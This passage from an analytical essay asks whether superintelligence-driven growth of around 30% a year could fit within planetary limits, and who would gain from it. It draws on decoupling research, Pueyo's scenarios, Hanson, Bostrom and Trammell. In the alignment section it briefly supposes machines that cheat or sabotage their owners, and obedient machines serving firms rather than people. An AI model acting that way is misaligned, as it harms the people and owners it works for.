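Economic activity is already damaging ecosystems, whereas waste heat would take a century or more to become dangerous at 3% growth. Sustainability scientists ask whether the value of output can keep rising while throughput, the physical flow of energy and materials through the economy, stays level or falls. If it can't, an economy growing by 30% a year would do great harm to ecosystems long before its waste heat became dangerous.

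### The economy as a physical process

Textbooks often draw the economy as a circle in which households sell their work to firms and buy goods from them, while money flows the other way. In this picture nothing can run out, because nothing enters or leaves the circle.

In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that production runs in one direction, turning concentrated, useful materials such as coal and metal ore into heat and scattered waste. Physicists measure this scattering as entropy. His former student Herman Daly described the economy as part of the biosphere, which doesn't get bigger, so a physically growing economy takes up more and more of it. Daly wanted a steady-state economy, which would keep its use of materials and energy, and the resulting waste, at a level ecosystems could bear while knowledge and the quality of goods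 kept improving.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made famous the idea that resource depletion and pollution could end economic growth. A team at MIT built a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and mineral resources. When past trends continued in the model, industrial output and population collapsed during the twenty-first century. Doubling the mineral resources didn't prevent a collapse, because pollution then caused one.

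Ecological economists still argue that physical limits constrain growth. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) says the world economy can't grow forever because it depletes useful inputs and accumulates waste. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) calls green growth a "double fallacy" because efficiency can't overcome thermodynamic limits and new technologies also need materials.

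This is a sound argument against endless growth in throughput, but it doesn't establish when growth must stop. The Earth absorbs far more energy from the Sun than people use, and people can use energy to gather scattered materials again. So thermodynamics alone doesn't rule out twenty years of very fast growth.

Supporters of green growth think output can rise while environmental damage falls. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines green growth as growth that keeps natural assets able to provide the resources and services people rely on (quoted in Bartha, 2022, *Top OECD performers in green growth*). Supporters usually propose taxes on pollution, more efficient machines and renewable energy.

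Both sides use the word decoupling. Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows. If output rises by 3% a year and steel use rises by 1%, the decoupling is relative, and the economy still uses more steel every year.

### What the record shows

Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) conducted the largest review of the evidence, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*. They started with 11,609 references and kept 835 studies, published up to June 2019. Relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but absolute decoupling was rare. When countries used less material, it was generally during a recession or very slow growth.

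Between 1900 and 2005, world output grew 22.8-fold while material use grew 8.4-fold, which is called relative decoupling. The decoupling weakened after about 2000, when material use accelerated and grew nearly as fast as output. Carbon dioxide emissions followed a similar pattern. From 1960 to 2014, output grew by 3.5% a year and emissions by 2.5%, but from 2000 both grew by about 2.8%.

Trade makes some countries look cleaner than they are. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel, its own emissions fall but the world's may not. Researchers correct for this by including the materials used and emissions released abroad to make goods for a country's consumers. One study of 186 countries found that 1% more output was associated with 0.15% more material use by the usual measure, but 0.6% more after this correction.

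The results for energy depend on where researchers measure it. Economies need less and less fuel for each unit of output. But Haberl and colleagues looked at studies of useful work, such as the motion a motor delivers or the heat that reaches a furnace, and found no long-term decoupling from economic output. Economies have saved fuel mostly by wasting less energy between extracting the fuel and turning it into useful work, and those savings run out as efficiency approaches its physical limit.

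The most encouraging evidence is on carbon dioxide in rich countries. Between 2005 and 2015, emissions fell in 18 countries by a median of 2.4% a year, even after correcting for trade. Cleaner energy accounted for almost half of the fall. Slow economic growth of 1% to 2% a year also contributed, and the period included a financial crisis.

Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, studied 2013 to 2019 to avoid the crisis years. They found absolute decoupling in 11 of 36 rich countries. Emissions in those 11 fell by an average of 1.6% a year. At the rates they achieved, these countries would take over 220 years, on average, to cut emissions by 95%.

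They then calculated that emissions would have to fall by 30% a year by 2025 for each country to keep to its share, by population, of the carbon that the world can still emit with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. So little of that carbon budget remains that nearly any path now looks impossible. Carbon per unit of output would have had to fall ten times as fast as it did to meet the 1.5°C limit, and nearly four times as fast to meet a limit of 1.7°C.

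Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries should stop pursuing growth, but their own figures show that slower growth alone would achieve little. Britain's emissions had to fall by 16% a year. With continued growth, that would have required cutting carbon per unit of output by 17.4% a year by 2025, and ending growth would have lowered the required rate only to 16%. They would reply that they want to cut back air travel, large cars, fast fashion and industrial meat while expanding public transport and home insulation, whatever the effect on GDP. That is a better argument, but it is about what an economy produces more than how fast it grows.

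Most researchers in the field don't go that far. Haberl and colleagues examined the policy advice in a random sample of 125 studies from the field, and found that 64% took a green-growth view and only 3% questioned growth. Haberl's team thought this was odd, since so few of the studies had found absolute decoupling.

### How fast would resource use per unit of output have to fall?

If output grows by a fraction g each year, throughput stays constant when resource use per unit of output falls each year by

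d = g / (1 + g)

d is 2.9% a year at 3% growth and 23% at 30% growth. The table compares these rates with some of the fastest declines on record and with world averages. The material and world carbon figures are calculated from growth rates and totals in Haberl and colleagues, and the British figure comes from Vogel and Hickel.

| Case | Output growth a year | Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output |
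|---|---|---|
| World, materials, 1900–2005 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| World, carbon dioxide, 1960–2014 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Czech Republic, materials, 1990–2006 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| China, materials, 1978–2010 | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Britain, carbon dioxide, 2013–2019 | about 2% | 5.3% |
| **Needed for constant throughput** | **3%** | **2.9%** |
| **Needed for constant throughput** | **30%** | **23%** |

The world economy could grow at ordinary rates while using less material each year if every country matched the best performers. If material efficiency improved everywhere at China's rate, material use would fall by 1.6% a year with 3% growth. With 30% growth, it would rise by 24% a year, doubling about every three years.

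Even the best cases have special explanations. Much Czech heavy industry closed after the end of communism. China had very wasteful factories to begin with, and another study found no lasting improvement there after 2000.

The comparison is slightly biased against fast growth, because fast-growing economies replace their equipment sooner. In the long run, material use grew about two-thirds as fast as output worldwide and about half as fast in China. Ten years of 30% annual growth would raise output about 14-fold and, if those ratios held, material use four- to sixfold. That would still be an enormous increase in mining, logging and building.

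If the economy grew ten times faster, better machines could not plausibly keep total energy and material use constant for long. After ten years, each unit of output would have to use a fourteenth of the energy and material it did at the start, but some machines, such as electric motors, are already close to their physical limit of efficiency. Most of the reduction would have to come from people shifting their spending to things that need very little material.

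### The state of the planet now

Earth-system scientists have proposed nine limits, called planetary boundaries, for keeping the planet stable. These are the best-known measure of how much more damage ecosystems can take. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that people have crossed seven of them.

| State in 2026 | Boundaries |
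|---|---|
| Crossed, high risk | Climate change, loss of living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic chemicals and other new substances |
| Crossed, increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Within the limit | Ozone layer, airborne particles |

Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that all seven breached planetary boundaries are getting worse. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* adds that each is at its highest recorded level, and that the assessment raises doubts about whether forests and soils will keep absorbing as much carbon as climate models expect.

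So even growth of 3% a year is too damaging in its present form. But growth doesn't necessarily have to stop, because the boundaries measure particular kinds of damage, not output. The ozone layer is the clearest example. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) points out that it is healing because governments banned the chemicals that damaged it. The world economy kept growing after the ban. However, manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, and nobody has found an equally easy substitute for farmland or wild habitat.

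### Pueyo's limits under superintelligence

In the article that summarised the claim about friendly superintelligence and growth, Pueyo asked whether these limits would still hold if superintelligence made technology about as good as it can be, and considered four things that could grow.

Fusion might supply a great deal of energy, if a reactor can deliver much more than it takes to build and run. Waste heat would eventually limit energy use. Pueyo expects the limits on growth to loosen just after superintelligence arrives, then tighten again quickly if growth speeds up.

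Today an economy can run short of copper, phosphorus or fish separately. Pueyo's most original suggestion is that extremely good technology would turn nearly all of these shortages into a single shortage of energy. With enough power, machines could collect metals that people had scattered through soil and sea. Biotechnology might replace an overfished species with a substitute that buyers liked just as much.

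A rough calculation for copper supports this. Ordinary rock contains around 60 grams of copper a tonne. If miners had no ore left and had to get the about 25 million tonnes of copper that the world uses each year from ordinary rock, grinding the rock would take about 0.7 TW, or 3 to 4% of the energy people use now. Extracting the copper would take more energy, but the world might well be able to supply the total.

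The main problem is the amount of rock miners would have to dig up, which is more than 400 billion tonnes a year, about four times as much as all the material people extract today. Energy can make up for a shortage of copper, but not for the land that the mines destroy. Similarly, a perfect food substitute for a fish doesn't save the species, although it might remove the reason for catching it. Pueyo's single energy limit is therefore a limit on production, and an economy could stay within it while wrecking most ecosystems.

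Third, information processing relies on computers, which need electricity and several scarce elements that are very hard to recover once scattered. These needs might limit the number of intelligent machines without limiting how capable each one becomes. Pueyo compares the machines to a mature forest, where total growth levels off but species that process more information keep replacing simpler ones.

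Finally, Pueyo accepts that GDP could keep rising with no increase in throughput, for instance through trade in online services, though he doubts that this would make people better off. So even a critic of growth who writes from a degrowth perspective doesn't argue that physical limits rule out tenfold growth.

### Clean energy and perfect recycling

Superintelligence would probably help most with carbon dioxide, because clean electricity has no minimum level of emissions. Vogel and Hickel think rich countries can't decarbonise much faster because they have too few factories, trained workers and materials to replace their power stations and vehicles. Cheap machine workers would ease the shortages of factories and trained workers.

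Very fast growth could even speed the shift to clean equipment. If nothing wore out, about 73% of everything in an economy growing by 30% a year would be less than five years old, compared with 14% at 3% growth. If the new equipment were clean, most of the economy would be clean within a few years. But total emissions would not fall until somebody closed the old plants, which is a political decision.

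Recycling has the opposite problem. A metal can come back as scrap only when the product containing it wears out. If the amount of metal going into new products grows by a fraction g each year and each product lasts L years, perfect recycling can supply at most

share = 1 / (1 + g)^L

of what manufacturers need.

| Life of the product | At 3% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 74% | 7% |
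| 30 years | 41% | 0.04% |

Even a superintelligence that recovered every gram of scrap couldn't run a fast-growing physical economy on it. Nearly all the material would have to come from new mines until growth slowed. Pueyo expects very advanced firms to make products last longer where competition allows, which would save material overall but delay the supply of scrap. Engineers could also use less metal in each product, but to rely on scrap at 30% growth, they would have to cut the metal in each unit of output by about 23% a year.

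Little in history suggests that economies can avoid this build-up. From 1900 to 2010, world output grew 27-fold, and the mass of buildings, roads and machines grew 23-fold.

### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency saves less than engineers expect, because it makes things cheaper to use and people then use them more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose new lamps need half as much electricity to give the same light. If people then use a quarter more light, electricity use falls by 37.5% instead of 50%. If they use three times as much light, electricity use rises by half. An overall rise like this is known as the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

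When something gets cheaper, people and firms also spend the savings on other things. A family with a lower heating bill may fly abroad, and a firm with lower costs may build another factory. One study of Britain, included in the review by Haberl and colleagues, attributed a quarter of British economic growth from 1971 to 2013 to better energy efficiency. If that is right, efficiency has been at least as much a cause of growth as a way to save energy.

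Pueyo expects an extreme rebound under superintelligence. In his scenario, automated firms compete to grow as fast as they can and governments hardly restrain them, so the firms use every saving from greater efficiency to expand further. The result would be what he calls "generalized ecological disruption". This conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it depends mostly on the lack of government restraint, because a binding limit on total resource use would stop the rebound however efficient the firms became.

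In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, released in February 2026, Daniel O'Neill and four co-authors, including Jefim Vogel, who co-wrote the study of rich countries' emissions, argue that AI alignment is partly an economic problem. They say that if an economy pursues growth at the expense of people and nature, AI developed within it will probably do the same. They think explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because any gains in efficiency would be small compared with the increase in scale.

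Their remedies come from post-growth economics, a family of ideas that includes degrowth and Daly's steady state:

- Governments would cap the use of energy and materials, possibly including the electricity that data centres use, or tax environmental damage heavily.
- AI systems would aim to meet several needs well enough instead of maximising a single quantity. O'Neill and his colleagues call this satisficing.
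- The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" would replace GDP as the guide to progress. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need, and its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries.

The paper is right about scale, as the required rate of 23% a year shows. It also usefully points out that more than 80% of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but most of them look at one application at a time and miss the effects of growth across the whole economy.

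The claim that growth itself must be given up is less convincing. A firm cap on carbon or mining protects ecosystems whether or not a government also wants a higher GDP, and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals worked this way. O'Neill and his colleagues could answer that governments devoted to growth won't set such caps, or won't keep them once they start to hurt. They say the world already has the technology to stop climate change, but vested interests and misinformation stand in the way. That view would support their answer, and it is also a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would solve the problem by inventing something better.

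### Could value grow without matter?

The strongest counterargument is that GDP measures the value of what is produced, not the amount of material used. A better film uses no more electricity than a bad one, and a cure for cancer might be a small pill. If superintelligence kept producing improvements of this kind, output could grow by 30% a year with the same farms, mines and power stations. Resource use per unit of output would then fall by 23% a year, even if no machine became more efficient.

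*The Physics of Sustainability* points out that digital services need chips, cables and power stations. But computing could become many thousands of times more efficient, so this limit may be far away. The more serious difficulty is that people also want food, homes and travel, so how much digital goods can add to total output depends on how well they replace physical ones.

Suppose people spend half their money on physical goods and half on digital ones, and digital output then grows 100-fold while the supply of physical goods stays fixed. The table models what people buy with the same elasticity formula that economists use for bottlenecks.

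| Elasticity between digital and physical goods | Total real output | Price of physical goods, compared with prices in general | Share of spending on physical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 99% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 30 times | 5.5 times | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between digital and material goods is 0.5, measured output can never more than double, even if digital goods become unlimited. People would have all the films they could watch and would spend nearly all their money on land and food. If the elasticity is 1 or more, GDP can keep growing without using more materials. No one has measured this elasticity for an economy with superintelligence. It could fall as digital goods multiply, since people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy them.

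The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Material use grew about as fast as output after 2000, even as digital services spread across the world. This suggests that people who get richer from software still buy more material goods, such as bigger houses. But China and other countries were also building cities during this period, so the trend doesn't show that output can't grow without using more materials.

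Most models of explosive growth describe economies that produce many more physical things. In Hanson's model, factories and roads multiply as fast as output, and Binder's automated economy makes mostly physical goods. These economies grow quickly because machines build more machines, which takes a great deal of material. The argument that value can grow without using more material therefore better supports slow growth over a very long time than a sudden jump.

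Fixed supplies of food and land would also change what a given income could buy. Bostrom suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large GDP would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that it might not buy enough to eat. In the middle row of the table, food costs ten times as much relative to other prices, so someone whose real income had tripled according to official statistics could afford only 30% as much food as before.

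Rich people wouldn't eat ten times as much, but they or their firms might want farmland for other uses. Pueyo gives the example of biofuels, which have competed with food for crops and contributed to recent famines. Superintelligence might prevent this by finding ways to make food in factories using electricity. The price of food would then depend mostly on the price of energy, and poor people would have to compete with data centres and robot factories for electricity.

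## Who would benefit, and does alignment change the growth rate?

Hanson's growth model leaves out what the machines want, so selfish machines would produce the same 45% annual growth as friendly ones, provided they kept working and trading. But people may need the machines to be friendly to receive any of the gains. Friendliness may also slow growth, because care and oversight take time, or because machines that did what people really wanted might choose less growth.

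### What alignment might do to growth

Most writers who hope for a rich future think people need aligned machines to enjoy it. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, assumes alignment, asking what AI would do to GDP "if fully aligned and minimally regulated" in a world that conflict hasn't destroyed. Growth probably needs some alignment too, since no firm would hand its factories to machines that cheat or sabotage. But machines that reliably obey their owners would be enough for that, and the owners wouldn't have to share the proceeds.

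Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that fast progress brings, but that others will arrive before it does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may have to be in place beforehand. We could test how far alignment alone raises ordinary incomes by comparing countries that use the same AI but share its profits differently. If ordinary incomes rose only where governments taxed and redistributed those profits, alignment alone would not be enough.

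The idea that safety slows growth appears in the work of Bostrom and colleagues. They want techniques that keep AI safe "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty", which implies that some techniques would have all three drawbacks. They also fear that developers racing each other would skip tests and avoid controls that use a lot of computing power.

Hanson's equation suggests that some safety measures would slow growth much more than others. If safeguards doubled the price of every machine worker, the economy would still reach 45% growth a year, about two years late, because growth depends on how fast the price falls, not how high it is. Human supervision would slow growth more. If supervisors' work permanently made up 5% of production, growth would settle at 31% a year, as it does when Hanson reserves that share for jobs only people can do. Long tests of each new AI system would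 also slow any feedback from automated research. AI companies could make much of this measurable now by publishing how long they hold back finished models and how much computing they use for monitoring.

None of these authors predicts that a superintelligence would choose less growth. Pueyo comes closest, but he wants people to choose degrowth before superintelligence arrives, so that it develops in an economy that rewards cooperation and having enough. Daniel O'Neill and his co-authors similarly want AI systems that aim for enough instead of the maximum. Bostrom and colleagues, by contrast, list fast progress among their goals, partly because it might come soon enough to save people alive today.

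They give one example that supports the case for less growth. A planner who cares only a little about animals may allow factory farming while people are poor, then discourage it once people are rich. Very rich people might give up output for free time or wild land in the same way. That would slow growth after the boom but wouldn't prevent it. A fair test would offer people real choices between income and other things they value, then check whether AI systems trained on those choices recommend a smaller economy.

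### Living on capital instead of wages

Hanson and Bostrom both accept that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. In his chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which no single AI takes over, Bostrom compares workers to horses. America had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own capital. Owners of capital now receive about 30% of the world's income and workers about 70%. If machines did all the work, total income would be far higher, and nearly all of it would go to owners of capital.

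Bostrom suggested several ways people without savings could share in the gains. Many have pensions that own shares. Others could receive charity or government payments, or do work that rich customers prefer a person to do. Demand for horses recovered in a similar way, and the United States now has nearly 10 million because more people can afford to ride for pleasure. Bostrom thought a single country could support everyone on Earth with no more of its income, as a share, than many countries now spend on foreign aid. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that even a small part of the owners' wealth should let people "live comfortably somewhere".

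Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require the economy to grow 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 size, or about six doublings. That would take 141 years at 3% growth, 16 years at 30%, and 12 weeks if output doubled every two weeks.

Sharing more would reduce the growth required. Governments could pay the same $40,000 from an economy only ten times larger if they distributed between 24% and 36% of output. The speed of growth matters a great deal if people will share only 5% of output, and much less if they will share a third.

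### Who would own the machines?

The optimists' case depends on property and transfers surviving the transition. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists low regulation and strong property rights among its assumptions. In Hanson's paper, human incomes can rise rapidly if humans as a group keep a constant fraction of capital, a condition that would hold even if one family owned all of that capital.

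Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half holds about half of its wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help build robots or data centres. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, and the figure for American incomes today, before redistribution, is 0.42. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

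Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. They can also buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) adds that no index fund covers every startup, and that the fastest-growing firms often need so little outside money that most people can never invest in them.

But a shrinking share of wealth needn't make anyone poorer. Suppose the economy grows at a continuous 45% a year and a family's savings grow at only 40%. After twenty years, the family's share of the world's wealth has fallen by almost two-thirds, but its savings are about 3,000 times larger. So Hanson's condition is stricter than necessary if we care only about income. The family would still lose influence and be outbid for anything in fixed supply. Someone who started with no savings would gain nothing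 from these returns, however high they were.

Sharing the wealth raises another problem if digital minds count as people. A program can copy itself in minutes. If every new mind were entitled to an equal payment from a common fund, copying would continue until the payment barely covered the cost of running a mind. *Superintelligence 18* lists poor and meagre lives for biological humans as one of the possible outcomes covered in the next part of Bostrom's chapter. A basic income for everyone would therefore need either a limit on copying or a rule about who qualifies.

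### Firms that pay nobody

Pueyo's thought experiment begins where most writing about friendly AI ends. Engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, and the machines work for firms in a competitive market. For all firms together,

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Firms expand mainly by reinvesting the profits they keep. Those that keep more grow faster, so over time they come to make up most of the economy, whether or not anyone planned it.

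Laws, unions and the limits of technology normally restrain this process. Pueyo removes these restraints by assuming nearly perfect technology and neoliberal policies, under which governments mostly serve markets. In this scenario, wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to zero if machines are cheaper. AI-run advertising gets people addicted to buying and working. Firms that pay no dividends outgrow firms that do, until most firms belong to other firms or to nobody. Managers and shareholders lose their incomes along with everyone else, and firms produce mainly for each other.

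Pueyo is less certain about some details. He says people might keep some jobs because their bodies are made of common materials that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals. He also says it's unclear whether the whole economy would grow as fast as it can if each firm did. So his thought experiment isn't a forecast of faster growth.

Pueyo's argument does show that the word "friendly" leaves a gap, since a machine can do exactly what its firm wants while the firm does nothing for people. But the selection Pueyo describes is slower than it sounds. Suppose two firms of equal size earn the same return and fund all their expansion from earnings. One retains everything, and the other pays a tenth to households. When the first firm has doubled in size six times, the second is still about two-thirds as large.

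| Share of earnings paid out | Relative size after 6 doublings | After 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% |

Six doublings are enough to fund the $40,000 basic income. Twelve doublings of energy use would bring waste heat close to the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs. Firms that made modest payments could therefore survive until physical limits slowed growth, though they might keep falling behind their rivals after that.

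Another weakness of the argument about dividends is that retained earnings still belong to the shareholders, who can sell shares if they want cash. Owners lose out only if their ownership lapses or becomes worthless, and Pueyo doesn't show how the first owners would give it up.

### When a fortune won't buy food

It is harder to dismiss Pueyo's warning that a tiny share of a vast income might not buy enough to eat. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* imagined trillionaires in a world where a cup of clean water costs a million.

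When the supply of food is fixed, each group gets the same share of the food as its share of the money spent on it:

share of food = s·f / (s·f + (1 − s)·r)

Here s is the share of all income that goes to people living on transfers, f is the fraction they spend on food, and r is the fraction that everyone else, including firms, spends on food or on the land that could grow it. Suppose transfers are 5% of all income and recipients spend half of that money on food.

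| Fraction of all other income spent on food or farmland (r) | Share of the food that people on transfers get |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the economy, so growth alone can't solve the problem. If nearly everyone lived on transfers and firms spent 5% of their income on farmland, most people would go hungry even on $40,000 a year.

How likely this is depends on the demand for farmland from other uses, such as solar farms and robot factories. Land is cheap now. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but they think land might become much more valuable if these uses spread across the world. Hanson similarly accepts that robots might outbid most humans for space in cities, which may be why he promises comfort only "somewhere".

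Pueyo is right that income figures can hide hunger, but the remedy needn't be expensive. A government could reserve farmland for food, or give people land or food instead of money. Either policy would protect people from rising prices even if their share of total income stayed tiny.

### Could governments act?

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts inequality first among eight challenges for policymakers. Pueyo gives three reasons for doubting that governments could meet this challenge, even if they wanted to.

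The most convincing argument is that money and firms can move abroad. Trammell and Patel partly agree. They argue that after full automation, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Preventing poverty is a smaller task. By the arithmetic for the two firms, a country that took an extra 5% of earnings would end up about a fifth smaller than an untaxed rival after six doublings. It would still have become 50 times richer, so it could probably bear the loss unless its firms left altogether.

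Pueyo also says that banning particular features of AI may be technically impossible because software is so varied and hard to define. This would be a problem for safety rules, but a tax on profits doesn't require anyone to define what the software does.

His other reason is that people who lived on the profits of smarter machines would be like parasites, and he expects competition to get rid of them. This seems the weakest of the three. Pensioners already live off firms they don't understand or control, and the law protects their income. The analogy works only if the machines, or whoever commands them, can ignore the law.

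Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and security might let a regime survive without support from the public or even wider elites, and keep more of the country's output for itself. Governments might then be able to share the wealth but not want to. Voters and workers have more power before machines replace them, so the timing of any agreement matters. Pueyo also wants reform to come early, and he sees some hope in the possibility that owners and managers would lose too, which would give them a selfish reason to help.

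Bostrom and colleagues offer two other reasons to agree early. Nobody knows yet who will profit most, so a promise to share works like insurance. And a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear some of the risk of building superintelligence, so in fairness she should get some of the benefit.

### Growth and prosperity can come apart

Even if the gains were shared fairly, the growth rate might be a poor measure of how well people live. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that life is usually better in richer countries and richer decades. But he argues that this pattern doesn't help us choose between possible futures, because the one with slower GDP growth may often be better.

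His simplest example starts with an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. Statisticians calculate real growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending:

growth = food's share × 5% + quartets' share × 1%

As food gets more plentiful, an extra meal is worth less to people and its price falls, so they spend a larger share of their money on music. Growth is 3% when they spend half their money on music and 1.4% when they spend 90%, and it eventually falls to 1%. Measured growth has then dropped by four-fifths, even though people have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well.

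If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further. The economy would have as much food as one that never had quartets, but a lower measured GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu expect errors in official statistics to be too small to hide explosive growth, but Trammell's problem would remain even if the statistics were perfect. It disappears only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they get, as most growth models assume.

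Output of new products can grow quickly. Computer chips are newer than violins, and their output has grown much faster. Trammell answers that inventing more kinds of products spreads researchers more thinly, and that new products are hard to make in quantity at first. Both effects are plausible, but he doesn't measure how large they would be in an economy full of machine researchers.

He also thinks enormous growth is possible. If machines did everything, his central guess is a growth rate six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. He bases this on how fast machines might copy themselves, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Taking both possibilities into account, he gives a median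 estimate for peak growth of about ten times today's rate.

That happens to match the popular version of the claim, but the range around it is huge. If machines do everything, Trammell gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate, possibly below today's, and a one in four chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years.

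If Trammell is right, friendly machines could lower the measured growth rate. Machines that served people well would probably invent many new things for them to enjoy, and spending would shift to whichever of those stayed scarce. A government could raise measured growth by banning paid human work and beach rentals, because spending would then move to things machines can make more of, but people would be worse off.

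We therefore can't tell from a forecast of tenfold growth whether superintelligence would be good for people. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how quickly we are depleting the resources within our reach, and a separate index, based on interest rates and the value people place on staying alive, to see how well off they are.
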